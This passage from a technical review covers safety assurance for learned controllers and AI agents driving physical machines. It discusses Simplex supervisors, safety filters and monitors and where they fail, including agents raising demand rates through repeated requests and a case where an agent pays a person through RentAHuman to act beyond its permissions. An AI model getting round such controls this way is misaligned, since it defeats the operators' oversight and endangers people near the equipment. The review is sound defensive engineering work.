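Modular assurance cases apply a similar idea to the safety argument. Each module covers one part of the system and states the claims that other modules may rely on. If engineers replace the truck's brakes and the new braking module still supports "stops within 1 metre", the rest of the argument can stay as it is. British military avionics companies developed this approach so that the cost of approving an upgrade would depend on the size of the change rather than the size of the aircraft's software. Their case studies suggest it can contain the effects of a change, provided engineers drew the module boundaries around the changes that later occurred. Moving the detector to a car changes the speed, the surroundings and the vehicle, so few of the original modules would remain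 unchanged.

Conditional safety certificates, which researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer IESE proposed, leave part of the check until the machine is running. A certificate offers several guarantees, each with conditions that software can test. The truck's might look like this:

| Condition, with data at most 0.1 s old | Detector's guarantee | Permitted closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 lux | Error up to 0.3 m | 2 m/s |
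| 50 to 100 lux | Error up to 0.4 m | 1 m/s |
| Anything else | None | Stop |

Engineers write and justify every row in advance, and the truck selects one as conditions change. Research prototypes have applied this approach to cooperating robots and to tractors connected to other manufacturers' equipment. They show that machines can evaluate such conditions, but not that regulators would accept the result in place of their own approval. The drone would need a different response in the last row.

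### When nobody can write the full contract

All of this depends on having a contract, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that learned modules have no specifications. A detector whose contract mentions only the light level may miss someone carrying a large box in perfect light, even though every written assumption holds. Li and colleagues make the related criticism that contract frameworks treat assumptions as statements to prove formally, even though many concern an informal world.

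One response is to write a partial contract, such as a perception contract, which gives a set of acceptable detector outputs for each true state of the machine. The set must be wide enough to include what the network actually reports in at least some conditions, and narrow enough that the controller can keep the machine safe for any output in the set. For a person 3 metres ahead, the set might be all distances from 2.7 to 3.3 metres. The contract does not have to describe how the network recognises people.

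Researchers have built such contracts from data and used them to prove that a car with a camera stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. The method identified conditions in which each could operate safely and others, such as a low sun, that might make the system unsafe. The safety proof is only as reliable as the data showing that the network stays within the set. The set also depends on what the controller can tolerate, so a new machine needs a new contract.

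A controller has no access to the true state while running, so it can't look up the right set. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore learns a contract in the opposite direction, from the value the network outputs to a limit on that value's error. The planner can then leave more room when the limit is large. However, the limit is also a learned estimate and may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

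Another approach is to monitor the assumptions during operation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of such monitors, argues that safety-critical decisions should not rely blindly on a learned component's output. A monitor can measure light and data age directly, but it can only estimate whether an image resembles the training data. The monitor also needs its own tests, including measurements of how often it misses an unfamiliar scene.

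Monitoring also helps engineers investigate failures. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) traces a system failure to the component whose contract was broken. If the truck's log shows that the detector met its guarantee but the planner's assumption was false, the fault lies in their integration, and retraining the network would not fix it.

The maker can also restrict the machine's use to conditions for which it has evidence. A warehouse can install brighter lights, require orange vests and keep people out of the aisles where trucks run. The warehouse loses some flexibility but can largely enforce the contract. A car maker can limit speed and switch the system off at night, but it cannot control what pedestrians wear or carry.

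## Can a run-time safety supervisor be reused across domains?

Monitoring a contract's assumptions helps only if the machine can do something safe when one of them fails. A run-time supervisor is a simpler, checked component that provides this response by monitoring an untrusted controller and switching to a fallback before the machine becomes unsafe. If a supervisor works regardless of what the controller does, a manufacturer might be able to reuse it on different machines and skip much of the work of assuring the learned component.

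### The Simplex architecture

Most run-time supervisors follow a design called Simplex, which works in four steps:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions because it performs best.
2. A monitor measures the machine's state at regular intervals.
3. A decision rule determines whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe if it took over after the next check.
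4. If it could not, the verified fallback takes control now. It is usually something simple, such as "brake fully".

The same idea works for ordinary software. A computer can run an untrusted program to sort a list, check the result before using it, and run a slow but proven program if the result is wrong. A wrong command to a truck, however, moves the truck before anyone can check the outcome, so the fallback has to take over while recovery is still possible.

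According to Nesti and colleagues, engineers first proposed Simplex in 1994 as a way to test new controllers safely. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" set out the general principle. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In aviation, this approach is standardized as ASTM F3269. The first edition covered only uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM International, 2021), applies to aircraft systems more broadly. It covers supervisors for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products, and describes run-time assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance" for such functions. The supervisor's own components must still meet whatever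 assurance level the safety assessment sets, according to the scope text published by AI Standards Hub (2021).

### When to hand over

If the monitor lets the untrusted controller continue, it cannot intervene until one decision period later, and the fallback then needs some time to take effect. Let T be the decision period plus this switching delay. During T, the untrusted controller might send the worst possible commands.

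Let R(x, T) be the set of states the machine could reach from its present state x within T, whatever the controller does. Let F be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. The untrusted controller may continue only while

R(x, T) ⊆ F

where ⊆ means "lies entirely inside".

For the truck, F contains the states in which it can brake to a stop before it reaches the person. Say it travels at v = 2 m/s, T is 0.2 seconds, its motor can accelerate it by at most c = 1 m/s², and it brakes at a = 2 m/s². In the worst case, the controller accelerates as hard as it can for the whole of T:

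- The truck covers vT + cT²/2 = 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.42 metres.
- Its speed rises to v + cT = 2.2 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 2.2²/(2 × 2) = 1.21 metres.

The supervisor must therefore hand over when the person is 1.63 metres away. Braking from 2 m/s takes 1 metre, and delay and possible acceleration add the other 0.63 metres. This calculation assumes a standing person, an exact and current distance measurement, and faster brakes than those in the truck's latency budget. If T were the 0.48 seconds in that budget, the handover distance would be 2.61 metres.

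The rule transfers well between domains, but engineers must recalculate its numbers for each one. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² and can accelerate at 3 m/s² must hand over at 23.3 metres. A train at 40 m/s that brakes at 0.8 m/s² and can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² must hand over at 1,013 metres. Engineers have to work out a different F for the drone and the walking robot, because neither can simply brake to a stop.

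### Switching or filtering

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge but corrects its commands. With the barrier function h from the discussion of physical state, the filter chooses the command u that is closest to the learned controller's command u_L and still keeps the margin from shrinking too fast:

minimise |u − u_L| subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

As calculated earlier, the truck must brake at 1 m/s² or more when the person is 2 metres away. If the network outputs 0.4 m/s², the filter raises it to 1, but it leaves an output of 1.5 unchanged. A Simplex supervisor would not act until the person is 1.63 metres away, when it would brake at the full 2 m/s². The filter therefore intervenes earlier and more gently, which might suit a train with standing passengers.

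Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the drawbacks of both methods in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running, and its commands can chatter, or change rapidly back and forth. A Simplex supervisor can allow the learned controller only as much freedom as engineers have certified for the fallback. If their estimate of F is too small, the supervisor takes over unnecessarily.

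Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by preparing several fallback controllers in advance. While the robot runs, their software calculates a safe region for the current conditions and can switch between fallbacks. They tested it on path tracking in two kinds of simulation and on a real robot. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a network trained by imitation was driving. With this method, a manufacturer moving a supervisor to a new machine could have fewer safe regions to certify by hand, but would still need fallbacks designed for that machine.

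### One architecture on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex supervisors for two very different machines. Both run on the partitioned computer described in the discussion of timing, where a hypervisor separates the neural network from the safety-critical software.

The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The researchers estimated the region from which a simple controller can recover the pole, and expressed it as

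xᵀPx < 1

where x contains the two angles and their rates of change, and P is a matrix that sets the region's shape. The monitor calculates xᵀPx every 2 milliseconds. If it reaches 1, the simple controller takes over, and the network gets control back only when the value falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. The monitor also checks that the network's commands are arriving on time.

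When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network's commands drove it towards instability. The supervisor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. The paper doesn't report the switching time separately, but the calculations behind the decision took less than 0.004 ms, so most of any delay would come from waiting for the next cycle. The full exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms over 10,000 samples, just within the 4 ms control period.

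This supervisor doesn't quite follow the switching rule, because it tests the pendulum's current state instead of every state reachable before the next check. The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee requires looking a step ahead. They left this out because time and computing power were limited and their region was a cautious estimate, and they saw no failures from the omission. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable states on the sampled boundary, though they accept that this is not proof.

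The second machine is a small wheeled rover that drives along corridors. Its wheels slip, so the researchers set its safety zones by experiment. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the supervisor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it until a person approves a restart. In one test, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the supervisor commanded a stop within one 100 ms laser-scanning cycle. In another, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The supervisor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

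The division into network, monitor and fallback worked on both machines, but the researchers had to design a new monitor and fallback for each. Some details of the rover's monitor would be dangerous on other machines. For example, it discards laser readings from above 0.5 metres, the rover's height, so on a taller truck it would miss a shelf sticking out at 1 metre. Both demonstrations were short and done in a laboratory, and three of the seven authors hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

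### Monitors that forecast

Engineers sometimes lack equations accurate enough to calculate which states the machine can reach. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) proposes training a second model that uses the learned component's outputs and the operating conditions to forecast whether the machine will break a safety limit. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, points out that companies often buy learned components without access to their training data or internal workings. A car maker that bought the truck's detector could still build this kind of monitor without that access, because the monitor works from the detector's outputs and the operating conditions.

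Sharifi compared four forecasting networks in two simulators, one of a taxiing aircraft and one of a car. The networks forecast measures such as how far the aircraft would stray from the centreline. One of them, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, predicted imminent violations most accurately in both simulators, and Sharifi considered its latency and memory use acceptable.

What counts as acceptable depends on the machine. One of the tests forecast 3 seconds ahead, which is longer than the truck or the car takes to stop. The train takes 50 seconds, and accuracy at 3 seconds is no evidence of accuracy at 50. The forecaster is also a learned component, so it needs the same kinds of evidence as the network it monitors. A maker could more easily use it as an early warning than as the final safeguard.

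### From the F-16 to a Cessna

The best-documented reuse of a supervisor comes from aviation, where the "untrusted controller" is a human pilot. An automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, steers the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it on the F-16, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*.

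A NASA team later adapted the software for DROID, a small research drone, and ran part of the system as a smartphone app. In tests in May 2012, it repeatedly made the drone pull up or turn sharply away from mountains (Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012)). NASA then built the drone's algorithms into a larger software framework, which other teams tried on light aircraft.

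Work on light aircraft suggests that the structure of NASA's software needs only the "minimal modifications" for different aircraft that Tech Briefs describes, but that the engineering around it needs more. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports on a flight-test project sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning and simulating the software for a Cessna 172. The table combines the two accounts.

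| Element | Fighter | Light aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions | The same |
| Basic action | Take control, fly clear, hand back | The same |
| Recovery | A hard pull-up | Usually less than 2 g, with several escape paths to choose from |
| Needless activations | Some are acceptable in combat flying | Must be rarer, because pilots ignore or disable systems that interfere too often |
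| Path prediction and autopilot | Matched to the fighter | Retuned predictor and new recovery autopilot for the Cessna |
| Approval | Military | Civil rules for autopilots, terrain warnings and traffic avoidance |

A fighter can pull up hard, so its safety supervisor can wait until the last moment to act, which keeps needless activations rare. A light aircraft has to start its recovery earlier, which makes needless activations more likely. LeClair and colleagues found that having several escape paths to choose from partly makes up for this. The software kept everything specific to one aircraft in a separate layer, called a coupler, so engineers could replace that layer without changing the core.

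LeClair and colleagues made 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours and report few needless activations but also "critical deficiencies" in the software. Hook and colleagues tested a different version in more than 60,000 simulated situations, and it prevented 98.45% of collisions. It did less well in climbing left turns (96.61%) than in climbing right turns (98.78%), and its path predictor was also less accurate in left turns.

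Hook and colleagues then ran the software on over 3,000 hours of recorded Cessna flights around a Los Angeles airport. It would have intervened needlessly at least once in 34.05% of the flights, mostly near runways, where aircraft fly towards the ground in normal landings. The recordings lacked details such as bank angle, which the researchers had to estimate, so the true rate may differ.

This is good evidence that engineers can reuse a supervisor's principles and much of its code. It is weaker evidence for learned controllers, because the pilots were human, and for other domains, because all of these machines were aircraft. No published test has applied Auto GCAS to a car, which may need to avoid moving people rather than mapped terrain.

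### Does a supervisor remove the need to assure the learned part?

The argument for this is that if the fallback takes over in time whatever the network does, the network's errors cannot cause an accident, so nobody needs to prove anything about the network. Zheng and colleagues claim more modestly that a supervisor limits what the learned controller may do but does not make it verifiable.

The stronger claim does not account for how often the supervisor must intervene. As with the SIL figures, a supervisor's failure rate per demand is of little use until engineers know how often demands occur. The manufacturer therefore still needs evidence of the network's error rate, although a less demanding target may be enough.

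The claim also fails when the supervisor relies on the same faulty perception as the system it monitors. If the truck's detector misses a person and the supervisor gets its distances from that detector, the supervisor won't brake for that person either. Using the network's own confidence estimate doesn't solve this. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that a model can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and that its confidence estimate has the same blind spots as the model.

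One solution is to apply Simplex to perception as well. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs learned perception with safety-critical perception and lets the two cooperate, building on the idea that different algorithms or sensors are less likely to fail together. Nesti and colleagues similarly base the rover's monitor on laser distances instead of the camera. However, the rover's network also uses those distances, so a laser fault could affect both the network and the monitor.

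Separate sensing is a convincing answer for the warehouse truck, which can stop for any solid object in its path, but it is harder to transfer to other vehicles. A car that braked for every object its laser detected would often brake for harmless ones, and a train would need a sensor with a range of more than a kilometre.

A supervisor also needs a verified fallback. The drone can circle or climb clear only while its battery lasts. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing supervisors focus on collisions and local manoeuvres. It proposes checking whether each high-level command would still let the vehicle finish its mission within its remaining budget. The paper is about cars, but such a check could matter even more for a drone.

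The walking robot is the hardest case. Its fallback has to keep it balanced, and if only a learned controller can do that well enough, the maker must assure that controller directly. Using several fallbacks, as Jäger and colleagues do, helps only if engineers can certify at least one for every situation the robot may reach.

Finally, interventions can cause harm. Hook and colleagues warn that needless activations could endanger the crew, and found that most happened during training manoeuvres or circuits of the airport. LeClair and colleagues give a baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for US general aviation, and Hook and colleagues estimate that ground collision avoidance might prevent up to a quarter of them. By a rough calculation, that is at most about one prevented accident every 400,000 hours. At the rate in the Los Angeles recordings, about 370,000 flights would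 have a needless activation in that time. If one of those activations caused a fatal crash, the system would cause at least as many fatal accidents as it prevented.

Better tuning could reduce that number greatly. LeClair and colleagues also propose that pilots must be able to disconnect the system at once, and that the certified autopilot should limit how sharply the system can manoeuvre the aircraft. They suggest that regulators accept a small risk of causing a crash if the system prevents many more, as regulators already do for traffic collision avoidance. That comparison is reasonable for light aircraft, where the accident record shows what happens without the system. A new driverless machine has no such record, so its maker would have to estimate both the accidents prevented and those caused.

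## What changes when an AI agent issues the commands?

The supervisors described so far monitor a controller with one narrow job, such as keeping a pole upright. An AI agent, which is a system built on a language model or similar model, has a wider job. It chooses a sequence of actions and issues them through software tools or devices. If a manager tells the truck's agent to clear bay 4 before a delivery arrives, the agent has to decide which pallets to move, in what order, and where to put them.

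### Two ways to connect a model to a machine

A language model can call devices as tools. Each device comes with a list of operations, such as "lift fork to 2 metres", and the model picks an operation and its settings. Software passes the request to the device and returns the device's reply, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard, which gives agents a shared layer of drivers for physical equipment. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, caution that such a layer does not show that the sensors are calibrated or that the equipment is safe to leave unattended.

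In the other arrangement, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, such as small shifts of a robot's hand. OpenVLA, for example, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. Such a model has no list of operations for an engineer to approve one by one, because almost any movement is a valid output.

Both kinds of model are slower than the control loops beneath them. A language-model agent often takes seconds to choose a step. Google DeepMind reported one to three commands a second for the largest version of its RT-2 model in 2023, and OpenVLA's developers reported about six a second on a desktop graphics card in 2024. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, interprets the scene about 10 times a second and outputs 120 movements a second. Newer chips have probably raised these figures, but the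 pendulum in the last section needed 250 commands a second, and robot arms commonly control their joints 1,000 times a second.

Engineers narrow the gap by having the model output a batch of movements, which the robot carries out while the model prepares the next batch. This raises the command rate, but the model doesn't receive new images any more often. If a batch holds 25 movements and the robot makes 50 a second, the image used to plan the batch is about half a second older at the last movement than at the first.

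### Acting on an old picture

This problem is worse for an agent that takes 3 seconds to decide, because a truck moving at 2 m/s travels 6 metres in that time. The agent's information about the warehouse may also have been wrong before it started deciding.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives the instruction "move to the target pallet". The robot travels at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but its view is blocked and its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor. An out-of-date map shows the aisle as empty, so the planner proposes a shortcut. A filter that screens instructions for harmful content approves the instruction because it is harmless. The motor controller may also accept the command if it treats the map as current. The paper calls this a silent failure because every program keeps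 running and none reports an error. Preventing it requires a separate check on whether the evidence about the surroundings is good enough to act on.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a procedure for self-driving laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. The aim is to deal with changes in the equipment between a command and its completion. The software treats each operation like a database transaction:

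1. The planner submits a request.
2. The software reserves the equipment and records its state.
3. It simulates the operation.
4. It tests the simulated result against the safety limits.
5. The equipment carries out the operation under continuous monitoring, and the software confirms the result.

If any step fails, the software aborts the operation and rolls it back. This should catch many bad plans, but reserving a flask only keeps other programs from using it. Its contents can keep heating up during the simulation, so the recorded state may no longer match the flask when the test ends. A rollback also can't separate chemicals that have already been mixed.

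### When "success" only means that the command arrived

*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, describes two ways a tool's reply can mislead an agent. A device may acknowledge a command that then has no effect. For example, the truck's fork might report "success" because its motor controller accepted the command, even though the fork is jammed. Or the action may work but the reply never arrives.

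A missing reply is especially hard to handle when the action is irreversible. Suppose a laboratory agent tells a pump to add 10 millilitres of acid and the connection drops before the pump replies. The agent should resend the command if the pump never received it, but resending will double the dose if the pump has already added the acid.

Li, Liang and colleagues prove that no controller can guarantee a good outcome here if the two cases look identical to it and the pump can neither recognise a repeated request nor undo one. The controller must then make the same decision in both cases. Retrying risks a double dose, but without a retry the experiment may never be completed. The researchers note that this kind of uncertainty is a long-standing concern in networked computing.

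A more capable model would not solve this problem, because it would still lack information about the flask. Scales under the flask would solve it, as would a pump that ignores a second request with the same serial number. A maker connecting an agent to a new device therefore needs to know which of these the device offers.

### Plans, waypoints and safety filters

The truck's safety filter checks a braking rate, but an agent's output may be a list of waypoints or a sentence such as "go to bay 4". This is what Or describes as an interface mismatch. A filter's mathematics covers control inputs applied to a known state, while a learned model may output plans, program code or internal codes whose meaning can change from one version to the next.

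Checking each waypoint does not show that the route between them is safe, because two waypoints can each be 3 metres from a person who is standing on the straight line between them. Engineers can instead place the filter after the path-following software has turned the waypoints into speeds and braking rates. The proof then applies again, but it covers only the quantities included in it. A filter built to keep the truck away from people will not detect that an aisle is closed for repairs or that a pallet is too heavy for its shelf.

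*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that place an unverified planner above a safety filter. It finds that developers rarely report how often the planner proposes something unsafe, or whether a safe fallback exists when the planner and the filter both have low confidence. Any supervisor's safety case needs the rate of unsafe proposals, known as the demand rate, and agents can make it high by sending repeated requests. In one of Huawei's trials, a checker rejected 58 requests from one model over 18 short tasks.

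### What each research field takes for granted

Or reviewed eleven bodies of research and asked what each contributes to one decision, namely whether to let a proposed action go ahead. He breaks this decision into seven checks:

G = G_sem ∧ G_state ∧ G_phys ∧ G_time ∧ G_ops ∧ G_fallback ∧ G_audit

The checks cover the meaning of the request, the reliability of the estimated state, physical feasibility, timing, site rules, the fallback and the record kept for investigators. If any check fails, the system must change the action, block it, switch to a fallback or ask a person. In the example of the outdated map, G_state is the missing check.

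Or then rates what each field's methods provide or assume. This is a shortened version of his table, with some of his one-word ratings spelled out:

| Field | Is the estimated state valid? | Formal guarantees | Works with opaque models | Handles multi-step actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action models | Limited | No | Yes | Partly |
| Learned world models | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
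| Safety filters | Assumed | Yes, under assumptions | Limited | Partly |
| Run-time supervisors | Assumed | Yes, under assumptions | Partly | Partly |
| Uncertainty estimates | Gives a warning signal | No | Partly | Limited |
| Robot safety benchmarks | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulators | Simulated | No | Yes | Yes |

The two fields that offer formal guarantees are also the two that assume a valid state estimate. Connecting a vision-language-action model to a safety filter therefore doesn't combine their strengths, because neither checks whether that estimate is correct.

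These ratings are Or's own interpretation, as he says, and he heads a company, STATE16, so they are best read as an informed opinion. His finding that no field covers the whole decision is less surprising because he left out most work on standards and certification, a category that includes aviation's standard for run-time supervisors.

The review includes evidence that checks on a command's meaning can work well for their intended task. In tests, a guardrail called RoboGuard cut the rate of unsafe actions by robots controlled by a language model from 92% to below 2.5%. Such a guardrail would still approve the command "move to the target pallet".

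### How ADF-EA checks commands and effects

ADF-EA, Huawei's system, sits between an agent and its devices and keeps its own record of what has happened. Each operation has a contract with four parts. For a simulated heater, they are roughly as follows:

| Part of the contract | Heater |
|---|---|
| When the agent may use the operation | The requested temperature is between 20 and 100°C |
| Intended effect | The sample reaches 79 to 81°C |
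| Evidence required | Three consecutive readings, a second apart and at most 20 seconds old, from a sensor separate from the heater |
| What to do after an interruption | Take more readings; switch to another device only under stated conditions |

ADF-EA never accepts the heater's "success" message as evidence of the effect. Until the readings arrive, it treats the outcome as unresolved and blocks any later step that depends on that outcome.

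The record also determines how ADF-EA responds when an agent asks to repeat something. Take a household robot that has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the door:

| What the record shows | Response |
|---|---|
| The robot tried to open the door, and a reliable reading shows it is still shut | Allow a retry, if the contract permits one and the allowance is not used up |
| The door was open, but has since swung shut before the robot could put the object in | Allow the robot to open it again, as a repair |
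| The robot may have put the object in, but no reliable reading confirms it | Take another reading or stop |
| The door is still open | Reject the request |

The record and the remaining allowances persist when the agent changes its plan, so it cannot gain extra retries by renaming a step.

Li, Liang and colleagues prove that under these rules, every completion that ADF-EA accepts is genuine and every repeated action has a recorded justification. The proofs assume that the contracts are correct, that the accepted evidence is true and current, and that every command passes through ADF-EA. The researchers say they have not proved that every part of their code follows the rules.

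### What the trials found

To test whether ADF-EA depends on one way of building agents, the researchers connected it to five agent frameworks, which are software kits for running a model with tools. They came from OpenAI, LangChain, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Each framework ran 15 simulated household tasks with ADF-EA and the same 15 without it, making 30 runs per framework and 150 in all. Every task had a planted fault:

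- In five tasks, the first command had no effect, and the rules allowed one retry.
- In five, the evidence was out of date, and the agent could take a new reading.
- In five, a device needed for a later step was unavailable, so the agent had to stop.

The agents finished all 50 recoverable runs with ADF-EA and all 50 without it. They also stopped in every run where they had to. In the 25 such runs without ADF-EA, the agents always called the unavailable device before stopping, 50 times in total, even though they had the same rules in writing. With ADF-EA, none of these calls got through, and ADF-EA blocked none of the 197 permitted requests it received.

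By the rule of three, 197 independent requests without a wrongful block would support an upper limit of about 1.5% on the wrongful-block rate. These requests were far from independent, since they came from the same 15 tasks and one underlying model. If only the 15 tasks count as independent, the limit rises to about 18%.

Another trial shows that ADF-EA can obstruct legitimate work in ways this count doesn't include. The researchers froze the contracts and software, then defined six new combinations of familiar steps. ADF-EA handled five but failed on the sixth before the task began, because it looked for a step to satisfy a condition that was already true at the start. Three simpler methods completed all six combinations, although these runs had no faults to catch.

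ADF-EA's caution can also leave tasks unfinished when a sensor fails. In three household runs, the robot put the object in place, but ADF-EA never received evidence that it had. ADF-EA blocked four attempts to repeat the action and did not let the robot close the door, so none of the three tasks was completed. An unfinished task is probably the right result when the robot is working with a cabinet, but not when a drone is in flight.

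### Reuse across device domains

The researchers used the same core software for three kinds of simulated equipment. In the heating process, ADF-EA raised the number of completed scenarios from two to all four, partly by switching to a second recording device when the first became unavailable. In the household simulator, it ran the cabinet tasks and similar ones. With a robot arm, it rejected all eight actions that had no effect and blocked all six attempts to continue with an unavailable skill.

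Each kind of equipment needed its own contracts and its own adapter to translate readings into facts such as "the door is open". An early adapter for the household tasks left out which object each command was meant for, and ADF-EA missed eight commands aimed at the wrong target. After the researchers added that information, ADF-EA rejected all 26 such commands in a new set and accepted all 26 correct ones, with no change to the core. The rules about evidence and retries transferred, but how well they worked depended on the local knowledge in the contracts and adapters.

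These trials cannot show how often ADF-EA would fail on real equipment. The developers tested their own system and chose the faults, so the results do not measure how common such faults are. In the household and robot-arm tests, the evidence came directly from the simulator's internal state, which is more reliable than any camera. The heating test ran on a simulated clock. The tasks took place one step at a time, and nobody walked into the scene between a reading and the action that relied on it.

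For the truck, ADF-EA might be a good way to confirm that a pallet is on its shelf before the agent reports the job done. It would not stop the truck for a person, because Li, Liang and colleagues leave continuous control to the device. The truck would still need the detector, the braking module and the timing argument for both.

### Where each field puts the boundary

Al-Refai and colleagues compare fields by the point at which an agent's interpretation has a physical consequence. The table combines their account of power grids and robots with the laboratory design in *Safe-SDL*.

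| Field | Boundary | What checks the proposal | Example of a remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Between the solver and the grid | Conventional software calculates voltages and line loads | The solver's data on the grid may be out of date |
| Robots and drones | Between the planner and the actuators | A safety filter or a Simplex supervisor | There may be no safe fallback when the scene is unclear |
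| Self-driving laboratories | In a software layer between the AI planner and the equipment | Operating limits, a simulation and a safety filter | The simulation may not match the real chemicals |

Much of this follows from the time available. There is time for a full calculation when an engineer is studying tomorrow's grid, but not when a robot is about to hit somebody. A laboratory can simulate a reaction before starting it, but still needs fast monitoring while it runs in case it gets out of control.

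In the power industry, the language model typically interprets the engineer's request, and established software does the calculations. Some systems only give advice. GAIA, for example, leaves the final decision to human dispatchers, but its errors can still cause harm. Al-Refai and colleagues report that in rare events GAIA's correct recommendations could come late or lack urgency, and they warn that advice can sway operators who are short of time.

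A company could use the same language model in all three fields, but the lower-level checks on its commands would have little in common. A power-flow calculation doesn't apply to a walking robot, and a laboratory simulation runs too slowly to keep the robot balanced.

An agent may also be able to get around the boundary by hiring a person. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, an online marketplace where an agent can post a paid task, choose an applicant and release the payment. A 2026 study of 303 tasks on the site traced 99 to the kinds of software connection that agents use. An agent without permission to open a valve could, in principle, pay somebody to open it, and no filter on the valve's controller would distinguish that person from any other operator.

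### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers machine learning, language models and agents in "operational technology", the equipment and software that run physical processes. It asks operators to do four things:

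- Understand the risks of AI and train staff in them.
- Decide whether there is a good case for using AI at all, and protect the data it needs.
- Set up governance and test models continuously.
- Build in human oversight and failsafes, and include AI in plans for responding to incidents.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no failure rates or time limits, so an operator could follow it and still have no safety case. Its most useful part for placing an agent describes where AI normally sits in a plant, using the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial systems into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervision of a process or site at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

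An agent that calls device drivers directly doesn't fit this pattern, because it connects a model usually found at the top to equipment at the bottom. The levels between them often contain the alarms, limits and operators that would catch a bad command. A warehouse could stay closer to the pattern by having the agent list the day's pallet moves while conventional software dispatches the truck.

CISA also warns that AI can raise false alarms that distract operators, and that people who depend on AI may lose the skill to run equipment manually. Both problems weaken a safety argument that relies on a person to take over. If the warehouse's fallback is a worker who drives the truck by hand when the agent stops, the safety case needs evidence that the worker still practises driving it.

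## What would a shared structure contain, and how close do existing proposals come?

Engineers have proposed several shared structures for assurance, each a single set of questions or records meant to serve any domain. Such a structure is worth filling in only if it exposes, before deployment, assumptions that would no longer hold when a system moves to a new site or domain. For example, a truck's safety may depend on a worker's practice at driving it by hand. This is easy to forget when the maker sells the same system to another site, because the worker's practice isn't part of the product.

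### A minimal record

The twelve-entry record below is a synthesis of what time, physical state and interfaces each require, not a standard. The first column of values describes the truck, and the second shows what happens to each value on a train that travels at 40 m/s and brakes at 0.8 m/s². If the train reacted within half a second, as the truck does, it would need 1,020 metres to stop, 20 of them before braking began.

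| Entry | Truck | Train | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | | | |
| Latency, image to brakes | At most 0.5 s (longest total 0.48 s) | Brakes may take seconds to build up force, at 40 m per second | Measure again |
| Data age at the braking module | At most 0.23 s | The same, if the train has the same computer and runs nothing else on it | Holds |
| Tolerated misses | One in any five images, at a cost of 0.2 m each | Each miss costs 4 m, and nobody knows how misses cluster at long range | Measure again |
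| **Physical state** | | | |
| Safe set | No contact with a person | Must also exclude trees and rocks, which could injure passengers | Fails |
| Starting conditions | Person at least 3 m ahead when first in view | Person at least 1,020 m ahead, but bends hide the track and people step onto it much closer | Fails |
| Estimation error | Own speed within 0.1 m/s, which needs 10 cm of margin | The same error needs 5 m of margin | Recalculate |
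| Available safe states | Standing still | Standing still, except in places such as a burning tunnel | Fails in places |
| **Interface** | | | |
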